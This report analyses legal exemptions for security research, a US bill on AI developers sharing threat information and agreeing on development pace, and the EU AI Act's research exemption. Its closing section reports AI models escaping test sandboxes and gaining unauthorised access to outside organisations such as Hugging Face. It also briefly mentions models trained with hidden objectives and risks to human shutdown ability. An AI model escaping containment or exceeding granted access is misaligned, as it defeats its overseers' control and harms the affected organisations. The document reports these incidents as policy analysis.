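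These sources have an interest in wider protection, and a survey can't measure how many projects people never began. But the threats against Felten are documented, as is Halderman's delay, and such delays harm the public. Specter notes that many federal actions to protect consumers began with flaws that independent researchers found.

Most of this evidence concerns permission, hacking law and the threat of lawsuits, and much less concerns the condition on findings. In 2018, researchers asked the Copyright Office to remove that condition but failed to convince it that the wording had stopped any work. A loosely worded condition on findings may therefore deter people less than a requirement to ask the manufacturer first, though researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice rarely record which clause worried the lawyer.

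Criminals do misuse what security researchers publish. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz to show that Windows exposed users' passwords. He had warned Microsoft first, but the company did not treat the problem as serious. Attackers adopted the tool, and the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused billions of dollars in damage, used a version of its technique to spread. Mimikatz also became a standard tool for legitimate network testing. A ban on publishing it might have slowed some attackers, but it would also have removed pressure on Microsoft to fix the weakness. The case did not involve section 1201 or its exemption.

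People have also misused the research label. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding researchers, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. On appeal he argued that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2025, so a company can't make a data theft legitimate research by authorising it afterwards.

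## Sharing threat information: the 2015 US cybersecurity law and the 2026 AI antitrust bill

Companies that want to warn each other about attacks worry about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other. In 2015 Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. A bill that two senators introduced in July 2026 would give AI developers similar protection, and would also protect some agreements to delay or limit AI development.

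### Why competitors hesitate to share

If two banks tell each other what they will charge for loans next month, neither has much reason to undercut the other. American courts can therefore treat an exchange of information between competitors as evidence of a secret agreement on prices, or as unlawful in its own right if it harms competition. Even a warning about an attack, if it describes the fraud in useful detail, may reveal which of a bank's customers the criminals chose and what those customers were buying.

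In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing threat information with competitors. They said antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Companies then knew how federal enforcers would behave, but a customer or a state could still sue them. A regulator might also use a company's warning against it, or a journalist might obtain the warning through a freedom of information request.

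### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses all of these risks. Suppose a bank finds a malicious program on an employee's laptop that arrived by email and sends stolen passwords to a server abroad. The sender's address, the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the program count as "cyber threat indicators", because other companies need them to recognise the attack. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2018) lets the bank share them for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a computer system or the information in it from a threat or a security flaw. The bank may have other motives as well, such as impressing its regulator, because the law doesn't require this to be its only purpose.

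The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A streaming company therefore can't treat password sharing as a cyber threat. The exclusion may be a problem for AI developers, because someone who asks a chatbot millions of questions in order to copy it may be breaking little more than the terms of use.

Before sharing, the bank must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. This duty covers only what the bank knows to be personal information when it shares. The bank would have to delete the employee's name if it had nothing to do with the attack, but could leave in the sender's address, even if the address belonged to an innocent person whose account the criminals had taken over.

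In return, the bank gets several protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act.
- Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators, or by helping each other against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes.
- Nobody can obtain the indicators it gives the government through freedom of information laws.
- Regulators may not use those indicators to take action over a company's lawful activities, though they may draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules.

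The Act's antitrust protection has limits that depend on the content of what is shared. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation or boycotts, and it does not permit competitors to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A court can check whether a message contains a customer list, for example, without deciding why somebody sent it.

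A company that receives the bank's indicators may use them for cybersecurity purposes and must obey any lawful restrictions the bank attached. The Act authorises no other use by companies.

### Government uses beyond cybersecurity

The government has more freedom. Federal agencies may use the indicators they receive "solely for" the purposes on a list, but the list is long:

- protecting computer systems, and identifying threats, their sources and security flaws
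- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to a serious threat to a child, including sexual exploitation, and prosecuting those responsible
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the specific threats above, as well as fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

Only the first of these requires a link to cybersecurity. Prosecutors could use the bank's indicators to help show that an engineer had carried a rival's designs out of a building on paper, even though no hacking was involved. State and local governments may use indicators for the same purposes. The word "solely" still excludes many other uses, such as collecting unpaid taxes or investigating minor drug offences.

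Congress included the law enforcement uses in the law's original text, whereas the EU opened its Eurodac fingerprint database to the police years after creating it. Companies could therefore consider those uses before deciding whether to share, but people whose details appear in an indicator had no choice about sharing.

The Act also requires checks on how shared information is later used, which few exemptions do. Every two years, the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of seven federal bodies must report jointly to Congress. They must review whether later uses of the indicators were appropriate, describe any personal information shared in breach of the Act, and state how many times the government used shared information to prosecute a listed offence.

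Recent reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). This is fairly good evidence, because the inspectors have a duty to look for violations, but it concerns only privacy breaches. Prosecutors could still be using the shared information often, since the Act allows it. The inspectors also review only the government's conduct, so their reports would not reveal a company that had used a competitor's indicators to win customers.

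The kind of data shared probably helps limit reuse, because a threat indicator such as the address of a malicious website has few uses besides blocking the website. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated programme that sends these indicators from machine to machine, and most of them come from government agencies.

### The sunset clause since September 2025

Congress set the Act to last almost ten years, until 30 September 2025 (section 1510 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*). A funding law revived it on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, a few days after that date. It ran until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the first lapse (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through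 September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026 but expires in less than a week. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on 1 November to accept the House's extension (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, so defenders have to share information faster.

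The main obstacle to a long extension is Senator Rand Paul's demand that Congress also restrict government pressure on social media companies to remove posts, an issue that has little to do with sharing threat information. Paul chairs the responsible committee and will not support a long extension without those restrictions. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials and does work on disinformation that Paul opposes.

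Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and his members already had sharing arrangements.

A sunset clause should give lawmakers a chance to revise a law. Daniel would like them to add AI terms such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. He thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI developers need to share, but clearer ones would help. So far, lawmakers have passed three short extensions and added no new definitions.

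The clause does deal well with information already obtained under the Act, because the Act's provisions would continue to apply to it if the Act expired. An agency that received the bank's indicators in 2024 would still have to keep to the list of permitted uses. Without this rule, the limits on reuse would end along with the exemption.

### Why AI developers want their own exemption

Developers often distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but the dispute concerns outsiders who do it secretly. Anthropic found that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff. A lab that loses its accounts with one developer can open new ones with another, so developers could defend themselves better by comparing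 what they see.

Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members very cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed at all how to counter it. He also said that distillation had helped cut the lead of American models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

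Just Security adds that in late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask either agency for advice on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill, and some of their evidence comes from off-the-record remarks by developers' employees. They accept that commercial rivalry may also keep the companies from cooperating, an obstacle that an exemption would not remove.

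### The bill clause by clause

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 5105) on 23 July 2026. Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House. In June, Latta had offered an earlier version as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

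| | 2015 Act | June House amendment | July Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose condition for sharing | For cybersecurity purposes | At most an insubstantial part of the use of the information may serve another purpose. | At most an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. |
| Delays and limits on AI | Not covered | Competitors may exchange information to coordinate them. | Competitors may agree on them. |
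| Advance notice of delays and limits | Not applicable | To the Justice Department and the FTC | To the Justice Department |
| Information that competitors still may not exchange | Prices, costs, customer lists, future competitive planning | Prices and costs | Prices and costs |
| End date | 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it | None | None |

**Covered risks.** The Senate bill covers the potential of an AI system to do any of six things:

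- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft or distillation for example, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the system
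- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The 2015 Act applies to actions against computer systems, such as sending a bank employee a malicious program, whereas the AI bill applies to what a model might do. Almost any advanced model could help somebody with a cyberattack, so the bill's definition would exclude few of the leading developers' models. The limits on the exemption would therefore come mostly from the purpose condition.

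**Good faith and exclusive purpose.** Developers may exchange information and assistance about a covered risk in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. The bill doesn't specify whether to measure that part by time or importance. Suppose two security teams talk for an hour about fraudulent accounts and spend two minutes on when each company will launch its next model. A developer could argue that two minutes is insubstantial, but a court might find that the launch dates were more valuable than everything else in the call.

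A developer that relies on the exemption must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the permitted purpose. This encourages developers to keep good records and makes it harder to invent a security reason afterwards. It also gives them less certainty than the 2015 Act gives the bank, because a court could not dismiss a lawsuit before considering evidence of the developer's purpose, so a start-up with one lawyer may still decide that sharing is too risky.

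Under the 2026 bill, developers who agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI must first notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need its approval, and there is no waiting period. The public can't obtain the notice, so customers might never learn that several developers had agreed to hold back a product. The bill requires no notice for sharing information, although Schiff's summary mentions advance notice before "any coordinated action".

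The 2026 bill's exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. This list omits two items that are in the 2015 Act, customer lists and future competitive planning. It also restricts only information sharing, not agreements to delay or limit AI. The drafters may have left those agreements out because three developers agreeing not to supply a dangerous model to anyone would be close to a boycott. An ordinary price agreement would still fall outside the exemption, because it doesn't reduce a risk by delaying or limiting AI.

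**Court orders.** The two versions differ over what happens when a genuine safety agreement seriously harms competition. Under the House amendment, the Justice Department or the FTC could ask a court to stop companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they had acted in good faith. Under the Senate bill, once the companies have proved their purpose, the Justice Department could stop them only by showing that their agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall; showing harm to customers would not be enough.

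### Information that "can be used for other purposes"

Both versions contain the same clause on reuse. A company that receives information or assistance keeps the exemption only if it uses what it receives for a covered security purpose and has "reasonable internal controls to limit the extent to which" the information or assistance "can be used for other purposes".

The last six words describe what the controls have to limit, though out of context they could look like permission to reuse the information. The drafters wrote "limit the extent" rather than "prevent", so some reuse may happen even when a developer complies. A developer might comply by sending the information to a security team separate from the sales and product staff, and by recording who opens it.

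The requirement to use the information for security is also weaker than it could be, because it does not include the word "only". A company that uses the information to block fraudulent accounts and also to adjust its sales strategy has still used it for a security purpose. Whether the company loses the exemption because of the sales use depends on the definition of "exclusive purpose", which differs between the two versions.

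The House definition is an output condition because it depends on how companies use the information. If more than an insubstantial part of that use serves sales, the exchange was not for an exclusive purpose. The Senate definition applies to the "relevant action". If that action is the exchange, and both companies exchanged the information purely for security, a decision three months later to use it for sales might not matter. A court could decide that the later use is also a relevant action, but the House wording covers later use much more directly. The Senate version therefore relies more on the internal controls.

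If the recipient fails either condition, it loses the exemption, but the sender, which can't supervise another company's staff, stays protected. This is a re-entry clause, since it puts the recipient back under ordinary antitrust law. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the recipient broke that law, and using a competitor's information to set one's own prices is not always illegal.

### An example with two AI developers

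Suppose a developer called Alder notices 300 accounts trying to copy its best model and warns a competitor called Birch. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Just Security cites, considers account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts useful for such a warning. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts produce the same code, and it is hard to recover the text from the code.

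| What Alder shares | How it helps Birch | What else it reveals | Would the content limits exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and payment details behind the accounts | Birch can search for the same people. | Some of Alder's real customers, if it has suspected the wrong people | Perhaps under the 2015 Act, as a customer list, but not under the AI bill |
| What each account paid | Birch learns how much the copier is willing to spend. | Alder's prices and discounts | Yes, under both |
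| The unreleased feature that the accounts were looking for, and its launch date | Birch can guard the same ability in its own models. | Alder's release plans | Yes under the 2015 Act, as competitive planning, but not under the AI bill |
| Hashed prompts | Birch can check whether anyone has asked it exactly the same questions. | Very little | No |

Birch's security team blocks the accounts. Someone on the team also tells the product staff that Alder will launch a new coding feature in June. If Birch brings its own launch forward to May, customers benefit. If Birch waits until autumn so that neither company has to cut its prices, and Alder expects this, customers lose. Antitrust law mainly targets the second outcome, but Birch has reused security information commercially in both cases. Under either version of the bill, the leak would suggest that Birch lacked reasonable controls.

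Alder could have avoided the problem by leaving out the launch date, which Birch did not need. Restoring "future competitive planning" to the list would require developers to leave out such details, with little harm to security. Restoring "customer lists" would be harder, because whoever opens a fraudulent account is formally a customer, and a strict ban could prevent developers from sharing the most helpful details. The drafters could instead let developers share details of suspicious accounts but not of any other customers.

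### Agreements on the pace of development

Public debate in autumn 2026 concerned the wider idea of letting developers agree on how fast to build AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver for safety talks. The Associated Press called the waiver narrow in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

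The sponsors present the Schiff and Banks bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) does not mention a slowdown in its title. But the bill would also allow developers to agree to delay or limit "development" and "training", so it overlaps with the wider proposal. Under the bill, developers would have to name a specific covered risk, notify the Justice Department and be ready to prove their purpose, whereas a general waiver could let them agree on a pace without linking it to a particular risk.

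A modest agreement shows why some developers want an antitrust exemption. An executive order asks them to voluntarily give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Suppose three developers think 90 days would be safer. Each can wait 90 days on its own without an exemption, but it may lose customers to the two that don't wait. If all three agree to wait, none falls behind the others, but under current law a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal whatever its effects.

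A safety motive would not much help AI companies defend their agreements in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. Supporters of the bill therefore argue that only Congress can make such agreements reliably legal.

The objection is that a joint slowdown also benefits the companies that take part. The company with the best models today could sell them for longer without facing better ones, and could honestly describe the delay as a safety measure. The Trump administration calls this "moat-digging", where a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. But in April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, a form of cooperation that doesn't require anyone to hold back a product.

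The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for a waiver. That is true of much joint work, such as publishing test methods, but not of an agreement to delay a release. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government also started with guidance on cybersecurity, in 2014.

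Groups that often disagree support the bill, including Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, accepts that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but thinks the exemption is well crafted to limit this. Google's head of government affairs, John Connell, said the bill would also help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks. The bill covers joint testing for the listed risks, but a benchmark can also help sell a model, so a second, commercial purpose could easily become substantial in this work.

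Just Security considers it "highly unlikely" that companies could abuse the bill's protections. The burden of proof supports that view, because a company with poor evidence of its purpose would lose. But the list omits some items, and the notices are secret, so customers can hardly challenge an agreement they have never heard of. Both are reasons for more caution, particularly about agreements to delay a release.

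On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of development. Executives can express the same opinion without agreeing on anything, so the plaintiffs will probably have to show more than public statements. The bill would not have given the companies an easy defence, because it protects an agreement to slow down only if they notified the Justice Department beforehand. Still, the case supports one argument for legislation, which is that guidance from federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs, who in this case sued first.

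Supporters have also tried to attach the exemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. In early December the exemption is still only a proposal, and the 2015 Act on which its drafters modelled it is days from expiring.

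## The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, exempts models built and used only for scientific research. The ordinary rules apply once a company puts such a model into a product. Commentators disagree about whether the exemption still applies when a researcher publishes the model or the developer's own staff start using it.

### Two research exemptions

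The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model and releases it or puts it to use under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data and keep technical records. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, so an exemption can save a provider a lot of money.

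These duties normally apply once a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Somebody must have "specifically developed" them for that purpose and put them into service for it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before anyone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. A company developing a product can therefore rely on Article 2(8) until launch, whereas a purely scientific model can stay exempt under Article 2(6) for as long as scientists use it. (The Act separately excludes systems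 used only for national security.)

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The developer of a high-risk system must either have a plan for such testing or do it in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises experiments.

In the Act, "output" means whatever a system generates, such as a prediction or a decision. Exempting outputs probably matters most for laboratories outside the EU. The Act can apply to a foreign developer when people in the EU use what its system produces, so without the exemption, an American university might be covered if it sent a colleague in Paris a table of predictions. Article 2(6) does not limit what the colleague later does with the table.

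### "Specifically developed" and "sole purpose"

The Act defines neither phrase. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, reads "specifically" as requiring a system built only for research. A general-purpose language model would not qualify, because its developer trained it to do many things. A research tool that a chemist builds on top of such a model is a less clear case. The article covers "systems or models", so Pistillo thinks the tool might qualify even though the model inside it does not. Another chapter of the same commentary contradicts this view.

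The exemption applies only if a system is both developed and used for research. The University of Girona's guidance, *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, says that researchers must meet both conditions and that tools already on the market do not qualify. A psychologist who studies hiring with commercial recruitment software is therefore using a system that the Act covers, even if she only publishes a paper. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, it is uncertain whether the exemption covers a system that a company built for practical use and later dedicated entirely to research.

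Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research", which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). The GDPR's recital on research defines scientific research more broadly, to include technological development.

### One model from study to product

A research laboratory at a company that sells recruitment software might train a model on old job applications to study whether a CV predicts how long someone stays in a job.

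| Step | Does an exemption apply? | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains the model and runs it on old applications. | Yes. Article 2(8) covers the development, and Article 2(6) covers the use if the study is purely scientific. | Whether research can be the sole purpose when the company sells similar software |
| It tries the model on people who are applying for jobs now. | Not under Article 2(8) | Whether Article 2(6) covers a purely scientific trial |
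| It publishes the model's weights with the paper. | Unclear | Whether free publication is a commercial activity, and whether weights alone are a "system" |
| The company's personnel staff use the model to fill its own vacancies. | No | Little, because hiring isn't research. Use by the company's engineers is more disputed. |
| The company, or a competitor that downloaded the weights, sells software containing the model. | No | Little |

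The first step depends more on the study than on who employs the scientists. Some commentators accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify for the scientific exemption.

At the second step, the two provisions differ because Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from its exemption and Article 2(6) does not. Yew and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a firm could claim to be running "in-the-wild" experiments while deploying a high-risk or banned system. An applicant whom the model ranks last could lose the job whether the firm is experimenting or deploying. The firm would still have to show that research was its only purpose, which would be difficult if it used the results to fill vacancies.

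The Act deals with systems that leave research better than the research exemptions in data protection and copyright law do. Under Recital 25, a system that comes out of exempt research must comply with the Act once somebody markets it or puts it into service. This also applies to a competitor that had no part in the research, because whoever builds the model into its own product becomes that product's provider.

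But complying at that point can be difficult, because the seller needs records about training data that the Act did not require earlier and the laboratory may never have kept. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether somebody must check a trained model all the way back to its origin, and consider that impossible in practice. A developer that might later sell a research model is therefore better off keeping records from the start, even while the exemption applies.

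### Publishing the weights

AI conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models so that others can check and extend the work. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper first posted in 2025, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that publishing them can end the exemption. They read Article 2(6) as covering only putting a system into service, whereas uploading it for anyone to download counts as placing it on the market. A university that does this could have the same duties as Google.

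A university that gives a model away may still be engaged in commercial activity. According to the European Commission's guide to product law, this depends on the circumstances, including how regularly an organisation supplies products and what it intends. Non-profit organisations can count as commercial, while charities and hobbyists who supply something occasionally do not. Wernick and Meding prefer to read "commercial" broadly because the Act protects fundamental rights and many high-risk systems belong to public bodies that sell nothing. However, the term would exclude very little if it included all professional activity.

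The Act also exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk ones like the recruitment model. Nor does the most powerful kind of general-purpose model get the lighter treatment that other open-source models do. Wernick and Meding suggest three ways for researchers to reduce the risk:

- They can publish only the model. The high-risk duties apply to systems, and weights without an interface may not be one. An online demonstration probably would be.
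- They can state that the model is intended for scientific research.
- They can use a licence that forbids risky uses, although it is uncertain how far this would limit their liability.

Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictive licence terms are rarely kept on reuse. This matters less under the AI Act than in copyright, because a company that turns a harmless system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties even if it never saw the licence. The remaining risk for researchers is that a regulator decides their own upload was the first release of a high-risk system.

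Wernick and Meding think the Act is more likely than not to influence research, but they base this on experience with the GDPR, not on a count of abandoned projects. They also accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first. They argue more convincingly that a university's lawyers will tend to advise against publishing when the law is unclear.

### Use by the developer's own staff

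Internal deployment means that a developer uses an AI model inside its own organisation without releasing it. This matters because developers' best models are often internal ones, and engineers use them to build their successors. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's argument that the Act covers most such use. It rests on several provisions:

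1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an AI assistant to its staff in Dublin has done this.
2. The Act also covers deployers, meaning organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and does not exclude those that built the system themselves.
3. If the assistant runs in California but staff in Dublin use its results, the Act can apply because people use its output in the EU.

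For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. Under recital 97, however, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Engineers usually use a model through a coding tool or an agent, so recital 97 would cover most internal use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

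The best objection comes from the same recital, under which the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model only inside the company, for work that is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect people's rights. Summarising staff meetings would qualify, but writing much of the training code for the next commercial model is much harder to call inessential.

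Pistillo still treats the whole matter as an open question. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) similarly advises companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. However, a company that keeps both the model and all of the model's output out of the EU would probably be outside the Act.

Article 2(6) would not exempt most of this work, because engineers who use AI to build the next product are doing product-oriented research. Article 2(8) exempts the work only until the company puts the system to use, and it can be hard to say when testing ends. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during training, with increasingly broad uptake. The same employees may have been both evaluating these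 versions, which is testing, and relying on them for daily work, which is closer to ordinary use.

### A comparison with chemicals law

Since so much depends on the word "scientific", Pistillo looks for its meaning in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats product-oriented research separately, which includes trials in a pilot plant or at full production scale. (Wyber writes that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions, but REACH does so for chemicals.)

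According to the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled if a laboratory has measures to minimise people's exposure to the substance. For instance, it might collect the waste and let only qualified staff handle the substance.

Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. His examples of AI research that would probably pass both are:

- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it
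- models for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. OpenAI trained some with an old design and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to trace.
- a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies, which Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Getting more computation out of the chips that train commercial models would fail the purpose test, as would developing a training method to fix weaknesses in current products.

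He also gives reasons for caution. Some pure science is done on a huge scale. For example, about 3,000 people signed the Large Hadron Collider paper announcing the Higgs boson. The GDPR's account of research doesn't mention scale. Purpose alone is also a vague test, because a laboratory may discover a new way for models to learn that its parent company then builds into its next product.

AI has no good equivalent of the tonne. The closest is training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. The Act already uses compute for another purpose, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Inspectors can check compute against records, as they can weight, but it is a poor measure of how many people a model could affect.

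A laboratory with 900 kilograms of a solvent can expose only a limited number of people to it. A recruitment model might take an afternoon to train on one computer, yet it could rank a million applicants, and anyone can copy it without using it up. An exemption for models trained with little compute would cover the recruitment model but exclude a huge model of protein structures that makes no decisions about anyone. Counting the people a system makes decisions about would be closer to measuring exposure, though it would miss other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

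Controlled conditions are easier to apply to AI. A laboratory can restrict who uses a model, keep it off the internet, prevent its outputs from affecting anyone outside the study, and keep logs showing that it has done so. But it loses this control once it publishes the weights online, so this reading of the exemption would make Wernick and Meding's problem worse.

### Too easy to exploit, or too narrow to use

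Yew and colleagues look for ways around the Act, as a security tester would with software. They call conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". An avoision tactic must obey the letter of the Act, defeat its purpose and make economic sense for the firm. They sort these tactics into three tiers.

| Tier | A possible tactic under the AI Act | A precedent they cite |
|---|---|---|
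| Staying outside the Act's scope | A firm runs its model abroad and has a person there turn the results into advice for EU customers. | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead. |
| Fitting an exemption | A firm describes product work as research, or calls a model open source while withholding what others need to use it. | Japan's whaling under research permits |
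| Moving to a lighter category | A firm presents a system for schools as a general-purpose model, which has fewer duties than a high-risk system. | Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would not treat it as a passenger car. |

They describe two tactics. One firm claims the research exemption but publishes nothing useful. Another hires the best researchers, patents their findings and gives up the exemption once it has few competitors left. Both tactics would harm competition and openness, but Article 2(6) does not require anyone to publish or share.

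Yew and colleagues also warn that research results could end up in products, but this does less damage under the Act than in copyright or data protection. If a high-risk product uses a research dataset, the Act's rules on training data apply to that product wherever the data came from. The firm still gains time, because it can develop and study the system for years before the rules apply. It may also avoid the rules altogether if nobody outside can trace what went into the product. Yew and colleagues had little direct evidence of avoidance under this Act, so their precedents show only what firms have done elsewhere.

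Liane Colonna, a law professor in Stockholm, asked in the title of a 2023 paper on the draft Act whether the exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", which means arranging one's affairs to fall under the lightest rules. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), an announcement of a talk on the paper, her starting point was that lawmakers had overlooked how often research now mixes public and private partners. Yew and colleagues quote her view that it would be "inequitable" to claim the exemption for results that nobody else will see. Her view conflicts with Wernick and Meding's reading, under which a firm that publishes its model to deserve the exemption may lose it by doing so.

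Other critics think the exemption is too narrow or uncertain for ordinary science. Wernick and Meding cite law professor Michèle Finck's view that the exemption is precarious in practice. Like her, they want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. Bizzaro and Napolitano argue that the exemption relies on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial work, and that small research centres have no compliance staff to interpret it.

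The words "specifically developed" also create a problem for people who examine AI built by others. The Act prohibits even the use of some systems. A researcher studying how a banned system harms people didn't develop it for science, so running it in her laboratory could make her liable. Wernick and Meding think the Act leaves very little room for such work.

These criticisms are compatible, because vague wording helps a company that can pay lawyers to find the most favourable reading and may also deter an academic without a lawyer from publishing. Clearer rules on when publication ends the exemption would help academics without making it much easier for companies to disguise products as research.

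### Agents that escaped from testing

The first enforcement cases may concern testing. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from environments meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

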